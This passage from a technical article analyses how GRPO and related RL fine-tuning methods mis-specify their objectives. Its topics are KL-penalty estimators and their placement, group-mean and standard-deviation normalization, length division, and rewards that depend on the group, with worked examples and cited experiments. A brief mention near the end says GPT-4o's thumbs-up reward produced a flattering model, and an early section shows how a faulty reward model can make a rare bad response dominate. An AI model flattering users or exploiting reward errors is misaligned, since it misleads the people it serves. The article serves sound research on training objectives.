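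The forward KL preserves more of the reference's behavior but protects much less against errors in the reward. In the earlier example, a faulty reward model gives a high score $r$ to a response with reference probability $q=10^{-9}$ and scores all the others 0. An exact reverse KL penalty keeps this response below 50% probability until $r$ exceeds about $20.7\beta$. Under the forward KL, the other responses have total probability $\beta(1-q)/c$, and $c$ must exceed $r$, so the bad response gets at least $1-\beta/r$, however small $q$ is. With $\beta=1$ and $r=2$, that is at least 50%, while the reverse KL would keep it below one in a hundred million. The difference arises because the forward KL averages over the reference's responses, so it heavily penalizes dropping common responses but barely penalizes making rare ones more likely.

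A developer who relied on the penalty to guard against an imperfect reward model would get much less protection than the paper's formula implies.

### A token's effect on later tokens

Language models produce responses one token at a time, and the KL between two distributions over whole responses is the expected sum of the KLs at each token. An early token affects this sum in two ways: through its own log-ratio, and by determining the context in which the model chooses every later token. The full gradient is

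$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})\sum_{s\ge t}\log\frac{\pi(y_s\mid y_{<s})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s\mid y_{<s})}\Big].$$

Many programs compute a separate KL loss for each token and add them up. This keeps only the terms with $s=t$, so even with k2 it gives only part of the gradient.

Suppose responses have two tokens, and the policy and the reference both give A and B equal probability as the first token. After A, the policy gives the two possible second tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the reference gives each 0.5, for a KL of 0.193. After B, their probabilities are the same. The KL of the whole response is 0.193 times the probability of A, so choosing A less often would reduce it, and the gradient in the log-odds of A is $0.25\times0.193=0.048$. A token-level loss gives zero gradient for the first token, because the policy matches the reference there. The loss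 therefore never penalizes the policy for entering contexts where the two differ.

With k3, the token-level loss averages forward-KL gradients over contexts sampled from the policy, whereas the forward KL of whole responses would use contexts sampled from the reference. Tang and Munos conclude that the k3 update isn't even a partial gradient of any existing divergence between whole responses, so the formula for the forward-KL optimum only roughly describes real GRPO runs.

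Putting k1 in the reward avoids the problem if the program credits each token with the penalties on itself and all later tokens, as it would with ordinary rewards. The gradient estimate is noisy, though, because the sum of the penalties over a long response varies a lot. Tang and Munos reduce the noise by leaving out the penalties on earlier tokens, whose contribution to the gradient averages to zero, or by subtracting the average penalty of the other responses in the batch.

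### Samples from an older policy

Generating text is slow, so a program usually samples a large batch from the current policy and then takes several gradient steps on it. After the first step, the samples come from an older policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The standard correction multiplies each sample's contribution by an importance weight, $w=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$. GRPO applies this weight to its reward term but not to its KL term, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*.

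If the samples in the two-outcome example come from $\pi_{\text{old}}=(0.7,\,0.3)$ but the policy has moved to (0.8, 0.2), then without importance weights, k2 in the loss gives a gradient of 0.286 instead of 0.222, and k3 gives 0.413. The gradient of k1 changes from zero to −0.1, which pushes the policy away from the reference. Minimizing k1 lowers the log-probability of whatever is in the batch, so it drives the policy away from $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

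The developers of GRPO have since corrected their own formula. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies k3 by the importance weight and reports that the gradient becomes unbiased. This repairs more than the sampling mismatch. Differentiating the product gives

$$\nabla(w\,k_3)=w\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta,$$

which is the weighted step for the reverse KL. The derivative of $w$ supplies the missing score-function term, even on the first step, when $w$ equals 1 for every sample.

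A programmer could easily undo the repair by having the code treat $w$ as a constant, which returns the gradient for k3 in the example to 0.300. With k2, however, the code has to treat the weight as a constant, because differentiating it changes the average gradient from 0.222 to 0.172.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* highlights tokens that are much less likely under the current policy than under the reference. When the policy's probability for a token is a hundredth of the reference's, k3 in the loss multiplies $\nabla\log\pi$ by −99 instead of the correct −4.6. The current policy rarely samples such tokens, but a batch from an older policy may contain many.

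The corrected formula weights each token individually, so it still leaves out a token's effect on later ones. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* notes that an unbiased correction would multiply the weights of all the tokens so far. That product varies enormously over hundreds of tokens.

### Tests by Tang and Munos

The derivations came before these experiments, and Tang and Munos first tested their derivation on a problem small enough to solve exactly. The policy chose among 100 options, with four samples per step, and they repeated every run 100 times. When the only aim was to reduce the KL, putting k1 in the loss let the KL rise as the parameters drifted at random. Putting k3 in the loss reduced the KL, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. When they added a reward, the correct gradient brought the policy closer to the optimum, and more samples per step brought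 it closer still. With k3 in the loss, the policy instead converged to the forward-KL optimum, as the formula predicts, and more samples brought it closer to that wrong target.

Tang and Munos then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a dataset of competition problems, rewarding it for correct answers. Putting k3 in the loss gave about the same reward at any given KL as using the correct token-level gradient. They suggest this is because the model stayed so close to the reference that the forward and reverse KL were nearly equal. Putting k1 in the loss led to the highest KL for the same reward, at every $\beta$.

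To see what happens further away, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL between them. With k3 in the loss, training made little progress, a problem that the mathematics test alone would not have revealed. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the KL, and including the effect on later tokens reduced it faster, particularly with the two methods for lowering noise.

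### Training runs with each placement

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared the placements of k1 and k3 in longer runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with fresh samples at every step and $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

| Placement | Expected gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | reverse KL | stable |
| k3 in the loss | token-level forward KL | stable |
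| k1 in the loss | zero | often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | biased, sometimes with the wrong sign | partial or complete collapse at every β |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every $\beta$ except 0.1. Qwen was more stable, though the paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about its stability at $\beta=0.1$. The stable Qwen runs gave results similar to training with no penalty, as they should when the expected gradient is zero. The instability must come from noise in the gradient, which grows with $\beta$.

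Liu and colleagues also found that k1 in the loss had almost no effect when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at $\beta=0.5$. A run with a 7-billion-parameter model matched one with no penalty for a while, then suddenly moved further from the reference. The damage is worse with older samples, where the average gradient is no longer zero. Shah and colleagues found that both k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward became more unstable in that setting. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which studies models that generate text by refining many tokens at once, reports that k1 in the loss drove the estimated KL far below zero. A true KL can't be negative, so the model had probably learned to lower the log-probability of the samples.

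Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable placements, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, on five sets of questions. At $\beta=0.05$, Qwen trained with k1 in the reward scored 6.2% higher, in relative terms, on two mathematics tests and 19.1% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were outside the training data. Llama also scored higher with k1 in the reward, but its gain was larger in mathematics (15.9%) than in the sciences (3.7%).

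Another comparison isolates the missing term better. Qwen was trained for 150 steps at $\beta=0.1$ with k3 in both the loss and the reward, which restores the correct gradient without changing the estimate. This run beat k3 in the loss alone on every evaluation. Of all the placements, it did best in the sciences, while k1 in the reward did best in mathematics. Since k3 in the reward alone caused collapse, the success of using it in both places is strong evidence that the gradient matters more than the choice of estimate.

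The results were similar when generation ran well ahead of training, so that samples came from policies several updates old. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, Qwen3-4B trained stably with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and unstably with the other two placements or no penalty. None of the four placements gives an unbiased gradient on such old samples, but a biased penalty that pulls toward the reference evidently still made training more stable than no penalty did.

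### Whether the forward KL is a worse penalty

k3 in the loss trained stably because the forward KL is also a divergence from the reference, with its minimum at the same policy. Its gradient pulls the policy back whichever way it has moved, at least when the samples are fresh. Stability shows that the update acts as a penalty of some kind, which is a much lower standard than following the intended objective.

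Tang and Munos call the construction a bug. Zhang and colleagues treat the direction of the KL as a design choice, provided that the gradient matches the chosen objective. They tested correct versions of both directions, regularly replacing the reference policy with the latest policy. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, the best score was 61.8% with a forward KL and 52.6% with a reverse KL. On AIME 2025, the scores were 48.7% and 49.4%. With a second way of implementing the losses, they were 59.6% and 57.8% in 2024, and 50.3% and 52.1% in 2025. The forward KL scored higher in 2024 and lower in 2025 with both implementations, and each contest has only 30 problems, so neither direction has a clear advantage.

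Zhang and colleagues' best result on AIME 2025 was 52.1%, against 40.6% for GRPO. This gap doesn't measure the effect of correcting the KL penalty alone, because their method also used different clipping, filtered the training problems and updated the reference model. DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty, scored 47.4%.

The gains that Shah and colleagues measured may also come from comparing k1 and k3 at the same $\beta$, which does not restrain the model equally in the two cases. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, $\beta=0.05$ leaves the worse response with a probability of 2.4% under the forward KL and practically zero under the reverse KL. They evaluated models by sampling at temperature 1, so any probability left on wrong answers lowers the score. Performance fell as $\beta$ rose with both placements, and 0.05 was the smallest value they tried with fresh samples, so k3 might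 have done better at a smaller one. However, k1 in the reward also did better at $\beta=0.005$ when they trained Qwen on older samples. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing rewards at equal KL, and found no difference on MATH.

Liu and colleagues' results have the same ambiguity. At the same coefficient, k2 in the loss kept a 7-billion-parameter model closer to the reference than k3 and gave steadier rewards, but k3 sometimes reached higher reward and accuracy in early and middle training. They accept that k3's weaker pull toward the reference might be useful late in training, when the policy gives its favored responses far more often than the reference does. For a response that is a hundred times as likely under the policy as under the reference, the correct factor on $\nabla\log\pi$ is 4.6, but k3's is 0.99.

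A developer might prefer the forward KL to preserve variety, but the measurements conflict. Shah and colleagues found lower entropy, meaning less varied output, with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, which fits the two-response calculation. Liu and colleagues found slightly higher entropy with k2 in the loss than with k3, although k2 should have nearly the same gradient as k1 in the reward. Liu and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.5, ten times the smallest value Shah and colleagues used with fresh samples, and a token-level loss leaves out part of the gradient. Either of these could explain the conflict.

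Whether the forward KL is a good choice probably depends on the quality of the reward. The forward KL only weakly discourages rare responses that the reward overrates. This weakness does little harm when a program reliably checks mathematical answers, and keeping more of the reference's behavior may help there. With a learned reward model, it is dangerous. In either case, a developer who wants the forward KL should write it into the objective and choose $\beta$ for it.

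### How the error spread

Schulman compared the estimators as ways to measure the KL, and his conclusions mostly hold for that purpose. Earlier RLHF systems such as OpenAI's InstructGPT put k1 in the reward, which gives the right gradient. In 2024, *DeepSeekMath* replaced k1 with k3 and moved the estimate from the reward into the loss. This combination gives the wrong gradient, as would either change alone. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made GRPO famous, used the same KL penalty, and other researchers copied it.

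Tang and Munos trace the construction through the pseudocode of those two papers to later papers that borrowed it, and warn that it may affect TRL and Open Instruct, two public libraries for training language models. They also found the token-level shortcut in such code. The models trained with it had improved, so developers had little reason to look for a fault. They would not have seen one in the training log either, because with fresh samples the logged k3 value is a correct estimate of the reverse KL. That value also falls when the developer raises $\beta$, since the forward and reverse KL both shrink as the policy approaches the reference.

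Public code libraries now offer the correct version, but users may have to select it. A later revision of Shah and colleagues' paper lists the settings for three of them. In verl, the user turns on the KL penalty in the reward and chooses the plain log-ratio, k1. SkyRL has equivalent options. In OpenRLHF, the user selects k1 and must leave the separate KL loss off. The developers of a fourth library, Prime-RL, appear to have removed the KL loss.

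These settings change where the penalty enters the calculation, so a developer who switches to them should retune $\beta$. Liu and colleagues also advise against normalizing the KL part of the reward, because dividing it by the spread of a batch or group, as GRPO does with rewards, makes the effective $\beta$ vary between sets of responses.

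## Checking what group averages in GRPO do to the objective

Besides the KL penalty, GRPO's loss has a part that turns rewards into a training signal by comparing the responses in a group. Each operation in that comparison can change what training optimizes, and a developer can check each one separately by computing the expected update. With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes only how much each prompt counts. More serious faults arise when dividing by response length makes a wrong answer more likely, or when subtracting the group's mean cancels a reward that depends on the whole group.

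For one prompt, let $y_1,\dots,y_K$ be the sampled responses and $R_1,\dots,R_K$ their rewards. GRPO gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s},$$

where $\bar R$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without the KL term, the step on fresh samples is

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i),$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response.

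### Subtracting the mean

With the group's mean as the baseline, the 7-billion-parameter model in *DeepSeekMath* improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. A baseline is harmless if it doesn't depend on the sampled response, but the group's mean seems to break this rule, because $R_i$ is part of it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the identity that resolves the problem:

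$$R_i-\bar R=\frac{K-1}{K}\,(R_i-b_i),$$

where $b_i$ is the mean reward of the other $K-1$ responses. If each reward depends only on its own response, $b_i$ is independent of $y_i$, so the average of $b_i\nabla\log\pi(y_i)$ is zero. The expected update is then $(K-1)/K$ times the true gradient, and the learning rate can absorb that factor.

If a policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p=0.2$ and the parameter is the log-odds of success, the true gradient is $p(1-p)=0.16$. With two samples, the group has one right and one wrong answer 32% of the time. The right answer then gets an advantage of 0.5 and the wrong one −0.5, so the gradient estimate is $\tfrac12(0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2)=0.25$. When both answers are right or both are wrong, the estimate is zero. The average estimate is therefore $0.32\times0.25=0.08$, half the true gradient, matching the formula for $K=2$.

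### Dividing by the standard deviation

Suppose a checker gives 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones. In a large group, $\bar R$ is close to $p$ and $s$ is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so dividing by $s$ turns the expected update into

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big).$$

Davis and Recht (2025) showed in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that GRPO maximizes the average of $\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts, where $p$ is the success rate on a prompt, instead of the average success rate. GRPO multiplies $\nabla p$ by 4.6 for a prompt solved 5% of the time and by 2 for one solved half the time, so the harder prompt gets 2.3 times the weight. A prompt solved 95% of the time gets the same weight as one solved 5% of the time.

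Because of this, an update can raise the GRPO objective while lowering accuracy. Suppose an update raises the success rate on the 5% prompt by 1 point and lowers it on the 50% prompt by 2 points. Average accuracy falls by half a point, but the objective rises, because $4.6\times0.01$ is more than $2\times0.02$.

The effect is weaker in practice because groups are finite. Bay and Yearick show that a group of 8 produces 93% of the large-group gradient on the 50% prompt but only 54% on the 5% prompt, where most groups of 8 contain no right answer. The ratio of weights therefore drops from 2.3 to about 1.3. The same calculation gives 2.2 for groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, and 1.1 for groups of 4. With two or three samples, the weights are equal because every group that contains both right and wrong answers has the same standard deviation. In the example above, GRPO would accept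 the change with groups of 64 but reject it with groups of 8.

Dividing by the standard deviation never changes the direction of a single prompt's update. Davis and Recht prove this for all methods where the multiplier on a response depends only on whether it is right and on how many of the others are right. The expected update then has the form $\kappa(p)\,\nabla p$, where $\kappa$ is some function of the success rate $p$. Dividing by the variance instead makes the objective roughly the log-odds of success, and training only on the right answers makes it roughly $\log p$.

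It is less clear whether the extra weight is a flaw. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call it a difficulty bias and remove it. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to the plain success rate. They also point out that if the model can learn to solve every prompt, all these objectives have the same optimum, and the choice affects only the path training takes to it. When the model's limited capacity forces a trade-off between prompts, the weights also affect where training ends.

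One argument for the division is that the plain gradient is very small on hard prompts. With respect to the log-odds of success, it is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. This is 0.0475 at a 5% success rate and 0.25 at 50%. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts and found that GRPO improved on the hardest ones, while the version without the division stalled on them. Using measured solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculated that the division raises the easiest and hardest problems' combined share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%.

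With graded rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation can reverse the direction of the update. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that in a group of two, the normalized advantage depends only on which response scored higher, not on by how much. Suppose one strategy earns 10 points 30% of the time and nothing otherwise, while another always earns 1 point. The first earns 3 points on average but loses 70% of the comparisons between them, so GRPO with two samples favors the second even though the true gradient favors the first.

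### Dividing by response length

GRPO averages over the tokens in each response, so the penalty per token for a wrong answer is smaller when the answer is long. With an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a response of 100 tokens and −0.001 in a response of 1,000. A right answer gets more credit per token when it is short, so the objective favors shorter right answers and longer wrong ones.

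Responses vary in length, so Davis and Recht's result does not apply, and the direction of the update can change. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, each with its own logit. The table gives the expected step on each logit, omitting the division by $s$ and the factor $(K-1)/K$.

| Response | Tokens | Probability | Step without length division | Step with length division (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
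| Right | 1,000 | 10% | +0.090 | +0.13 |
| Short wrong | 100 | 45% | −0.045 | −0.27 |
| Long wrong | 1,000 | 45% | −0.045 | +0.14 |

With length division, the long wrong answer becomes more likely. The update pushes the short wrong answer down ten times as hard per response as the long one. About four fifths of the probability the short answer loses goes to the long wrong answer, which started out much more common than the right one.

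DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning without prior demonstrations, wrote longer and longer answers as training went on, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues later argued that the loss might account for some of the growth. They proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which leaves out the division by $s$ and divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of by each response's length.

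Experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO. With both methods, responses grew longer while the reward was rising. When the improvement slowed, only GRPO's responses kept growing. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pre-training showed a similar difference in length. Dr. GRPO removes both of GRPO's divisions at once, so these runs don't separate their effects, but only the division by response length has an obvious connection to long wrong answers.

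*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a supervised method trained on both right and wrong answers, with the same way of spreading credit over tokens, produced longer outputs than one trained only on right answers. This separate evidence fits the derivation, in which the pressure toward longer outputs comes from wrong answers.

The fault also predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues found that all five public PPO implementations they examined divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pre-training, where the division is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

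A small ablation found little difference between variants of the normalization. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, for 80 steps with groups of 8. The four variants had average accuracies between 49.7% and 53.7%, while two runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% in its two runs, and standard GRPO scored 52.6% in one run. The derivations would predict a small effect in this setting. With groups of 8, the prompt solved 5% of the time gets only 1.3 times the weight of the prompt solved 50% of the time. Responses also averaged little more than 100 tokens, so they had less room to grow than the long solutions that reasoning models write.

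Hou also suggests that dividing by $s$ protects training from an unreliable checker, but the argument applies to expected rewards, and GRPO normalizes the sampled ones. If the checker is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, the expected reward becomes $(1-2\epsilon)R+\epsilon$, and scaling and shifting all the rewards in a group this way would leave GRPO's advantages unchanged. Wrong verdicts don't scale the sampled rewards, because each one is still 0 or 1. For a prompt solved half the time, with $\epsilon=0.1$ and large groups, the expected update falls to 80% of its correct size with or without the division. Two runs with 10% wrong verdicts still kept 91% and 106% of the improvement that an accurate checker gave, probably because Adam rescales gradients anyway.

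### The claim that the advantage is biased

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that GRPO gives too little credit to right answers on hard prompts and too small a penalty to wrong answers on easy ones. This is consistent with the proof that subtracting the mean is harmless, because the paper considers only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

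They compare $R_i-\bar R$ with $R_i-p$, the advantage a developer could compute if the true success rate were known. They acknowledge that the difference averages zero over all groups, but then set aside groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, because these produce no update. At $p=0.05$ and $K=8$, about a third of groups are mixed, and the average success rate within them is 14.9%. On average, the mean reward of a mixed group therefore exceeds $p$ by 0.099, and the advantages are too low by the same amount.

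Whether this matters depends on the update and not on the advantage alone. The groups left out contribute exactly zero, so restricting attention to mixed groups only divides the expected update by the probability of a mixed group:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{update}\mid\text{mixed}]=\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\nabla p}{1-p^K-(1-p)^K}.$$

The divisor is positive, so it changes the gradient's weight but not its direction. For groups of 8, the factor on $\nabla p$ is 2.6 for the 5% prompt and 0.88 for the 50% prompt. A mixed group on the hard prompt therefore gives a larger step than the true gradient. Its advantages are too low, but right answers to that prompt are about three times as common in mixed groups as in all groups, which outweighs the low advantages. Ordinary training also includes the groups that give zero gradient, which makes the factor 7/8 for both prompts.

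Right answers receive about the same 7/8 of the credit they should. In mixed groups, a right answer to the 5% prompt has an average advantage of 0.83, compared with a true value of 0.95. For the 50% prompt, the average is 0.44 and the true value is 0.50, which is nearly the same proportion.

Training programs sometimes discard groups that aren't mixed. DAPO does this and fills the batch with other prompts. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) proves that this kind of filtering only rescales the objective, because every prompt's expected update grows by the same factor. The prompts' relative weights would change only if the program resampled each prompt until it got a mixed group, which would give hard prompts more weight.

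The proposed correction, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), compares each group's success rate with a running average of the model's accuracy. It increases the credit for right answers and reduces the penalty for wrong ones when the group's rate is below that average, and does the reverse when the rate is above it. These multipliers depend only on whether a response is right, the group's success rate and earlier batches, so by Davis and Recht's result HA-DW also changes only the weight of each prompt. If the running average is 50%, adding HA-DW to GRPO with groups of 8 raises the weight of a prompt with a 5% success rate, relative to one with a 50% success rate, from 1.3 to 1.8. By symmetry, a prompt with a 95% success rate gets the same increase, although Yang and colleagues describe the method as reducing the emphasis on easy prompts.

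HA-DW improved the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 for Qwen3-4B, from 49.6 to 52.5 for Qwen3-8B and from 25.7 to 27.1 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. It also helped when added to DAPO and another variant of GRPO. On MATH500, Qwen3-4B's gain was concentrated on the hardest questions, at 3.4%. These results suggest that extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts is useful, whereas Dr. GRPO removes the standard deviation to avoid that extra weight. The improvements are not evidence that GRPO's expected update was biased.

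### Rewards that depend on the group

The proof for subtracting the mean assumes that the other rewards in the group are independent of $y_i$. Several recent methods deliberately break this assumption by giving a response a higher reward if it differs from the others sampled with it, to keep reinforcement learning from narrowing the model's answers. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out what GRPO does with such rewards.

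Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, to which the policy gives probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The program draws two samples and adds a bonus $\lambda$ to both rewards if they differ. The expected bonus is $2p(1-p)\lambda$, where $p$ is the probability of the first answer, and it is highest at $p=0.5$. The samples differ 32% of the time, and in that case the two values of $\nabla\log\pi$ in the log-odds of the first answer add up to $0.2-0.8=-0.6$. The true gradient is therefore

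$$0.32\times(-0.6)\,\lambda=-0.192\lambda,$$

which moves the policy toward an even split.

GRPO's update is zero. The two samples both get the bonus if they differ, and neither gets it if they match. Their rewards are therefore always equal, so subtracting the mean leaves zero for both. This happens in every group, not just on average, so more data, a larger $\lambda$ or dividing by the standard deviation can't help.

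Gao and colleagues give a general identity for any reward that treats the other members of the group alike. Let $\text{own}(y)$ be the reward that response $y$ can expect, and let $\text{ext}(y)$ be the total reward that the other $K-1$ responses can expect when $y$ is in the group. Define

$$g_\alpha=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(\text{own}(y)+\alpha\,\text{ext}(y)\big)\nabla\log\pi(y)\Big].$$

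The true gradient of the group's average reward is $g_1$, because changing the probability of $y$ affects everyone's reward. With a baseline that doesn't depend on the group, the expected update is proportional to $g_0$. GRPO without the division by $s$ subtracts the other responses' average reward, so its expected update is proportional to $g_\alpha$ with

$$\alpha=-\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

For ordinary rewards, $\text{ext}(y)$ is the same for every response, so it drops out and all three updates point in the same direction. When rewards depend on the group, the true gradient credits a response for raising the others' rewards, whereas GRPO penalizes it. Gao and colleagues compare this to a tournament in which any player's gain is a loss for the others.

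A bonus for differing pairs goes to both members of a pair, so $y$ adds as much to the others' total reward as to its own. The bonus then has a weight of $1+\alpha$ in the update, which is 2 for the true gradient and $(K-2)/(K-1)$ for GRPO. The share that survives is

$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}.$$

| Group size | Share of the bonus kept | Gradient in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/3 | −0.064λ |
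| 8 | 3/7 | −0.082λ |
| Very large | 1/2 | −0.096λ |
| True gradient | 1 | −0.192λ |

The gradients in the table are scaled so that an ordinary reward would have its full weight. Larger groups keep more of the bonus, but even an unlimited group keeps only half of it, because $\alpha$ approaches 0 rather than 1.

When the answers are equally good, a weaker bonus only slows the move toward an even split. When they differ in quality, a weaker bonus changes the policy that training ends with. Gao and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B prompts with four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and a bonus with $\lambda=1$. The policy that maximizes expected reward, including the bonus, chooses them with probabilities 54%, 29%, 14% and 4%. They predicted that GRPO would choose the first option 100% of the time with groups of 2, 88% with groups of 4 and 79% with groups of 8. In all 12 runs for which they had a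 formula, including runs with other estimators and other values of $\lambda$, the trained probabilities differed from the prediction by at most 0.018 in total.

### Matching public opinion

The fault does more damage when training is meant to reproduce a distribution. GlobalOpinionQA pairs survey questions with the answers that people in different countries gave. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer as a random adult from a given country, so that its answers would match the distribution of that country's answers. If $t(y)$ is the share of people who gave answer $y$, the reward for a response is $2t(y)$ minus the share of the other samples that gave the same answer. The average reward is a constant minus the squared error $\sum_y(\pi(y)-t(y))^2$, so it is highest when the model matches the survey exactly.

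With two samples per group, the penalty for matching answers is the same for both responses, so GRPO cancels it. This leaves only $2t(y)$, and the policy that maximizes it always gives the most common answer. Suppose 45% of people chose the first option, 30% the second, 15% the third and 10% the fourth. In theory, a policy trained with GRPO will choose the first option 100% of the time with groups of 2, 72.5% with groups of 4 and 67.5% with groups of 8, and will never choose the third or fourth.

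Gao and colleagues made their predictions before training the models. The table gives the squared error on 510 questions the models hadn't seen, after 200 steps with 256 responses each. The untrained model's error was 0.197.

| Method | 2 samples | 4 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Baseline independent of the group | 0.131 | same expected update | same expected update |
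| Team-GRPO (corrected) | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With two samples per group, GRPO more than doubled the error. On 97% of the test items, the model gave the same answer at least 90% of the time. Restoring the division by the standard deviation made little difference, and the error was 0.508. Larger groups prevented this collapse but reduced the error only slightly below its starting value.

A developer who read single answers would have noticed nothing, since the majority's answer is a perfectly reasonable one. The same is true of open-ended writing. Gao and colleagues trained on general user prompts with a reward of $q(1+\lambda D)$, where $q$ is a response's quality and $D$ is its average distance in meaning from the others. For two samples at distance $d$, GRPO's advantage for the first is

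$$\tfrac12(q_1-q_2)(1+\lambda d).$$

The distance can enlarge the quality gap between two answers, but it never gives either answer credit for being different. A larger $\lambda$ therefore narrows the policy faster. With $\lambda=2$, the number of distinct answers in ten samples fell from 4.33 to 2.65, while the average quality of the first sample rose from 7.58 to 9.04. The model answered 23 in seven of ten samples when asked for a random prime between 1 and 50. With the corrected update, the model gave 4.56 distinct answers and had a first-sample quality of 8.51.

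### Retuning the coefficient or changing the advantage

If GRPO keeps only a third of the bonus, a developer could triple $\lambda$. This works exactly when the bonus is symmetric, meaning that both members of a pair get the same amount. The multiplier for groups of $K$ is $2(K-1)/(K-2)$, which is 3 for groups of 4 and 7/3 for groups of 8. With $\lambda$ tripled, GRPO with groups of 4 reached the best policy on the four-option prompts. No multiplier works for groups of 2, because the bonus has zero weight.

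Retuning generally fails when a pair's two members get different amounts, as when the bonus is multiplied by quality. Part of that bonus only moves reward from one response to another. This part doesn't change the group's total, so it is absent from the true gradient, but GRPO includes it. Changing $\lambda$ scales it along with the useful part. In exact calculations with graded quality and continuous distances, the best coefficient Gao and colleagues found gave 11% of the achievable objective with groups of 2, 89% with groups of 4 and 96% with groups of 8. Retuning may therefore be good enough for large groups, if the developer knows it is needed.

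Their correction, Team-GRPO, replaces the advantage with

$$A_k=R(\mathcal G)-\frac{K}{K-1}\,R(\mathcal G\setminus\{y_k\}),$$

where $R(\mathcal G)$ is the total reward of the group and $R(\mathcal G\setminus\{y_k\})$ is the total recomputed as if response $k$ had never been drawn. The second term doesn't depend on $y_k$, so it is a valid baseline, and the expected update is proportional to the true gradient. For rewards based on pairs, the program already has every quantity it needs. If a judge model scores the whole set, each group needs $K$ more calls to the judge. With two samples, removing one leaves nothing to compare, so Team-GRPO estimates the baseline from the remaining response and the rest of the batch.

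The corrected update is noisier than the group-mean version. In exact calculations with one diversity bonus, its variance was 1.1 to 2.1 times as high for the tested group sizes of 4 or more, and 5.3 times as high for groups of 3. Using more prompts per step reduces the noise but does not reduce GRPO's error.

A designer may want each response judged on its own reward, with the others taken as given, rather than on the group's total reward. This corresponds to $\alpha=0$, and GRPO comes close to it in large groups, with $\alpha$ at −0.03 for 32 samples. But Gao and colleagues point out that the methods they examined are evaluated on properties of the whole set, such as how many valid answers it covers, so the designers of those methods evidently wanted $\alpha=1$. One of these methods, GAPO, penalizes answers that are common within groups of 32, and GRPO keeps 15/31 of that penalty. GAPO's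 developers had argued that the update was unbiased because the reward formula does not contain the policy's parameters. That rules out a missing path-wise term, but the group's mean reward still depends on the response whose reward it is subtracted from.

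## Testing a loss before training with it

A developer can find most of the flaws described so far with calculations on two or three responses, which take a day or two and don't require a GPU. The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort.

1. Write down the intended objective without looking at the loss. State it in terms of the policy and people's true preferences, and say what the right policy would be for one concrete prompt. This takes an hour at most. It can't show whether the intention is a good one: OpenAI could have described its thumbs-up reward for GPT-4o with perfect clarity and still trained a flatterer.

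2. Solve for the population minimizer on two or three responses. Give each response its own free score or logit, choose the preference probabilities, set the derivative of the expected loss to zero, and compare the result with the intended optimum. At least one case should have three responses, annotators who disagree and unequal pair counts, because two responses can't reveal a dependence on which pairs annotators compare. This takes a page of algebra or a few lines of code, but it covers only unlimited data and a model that can represent anything.

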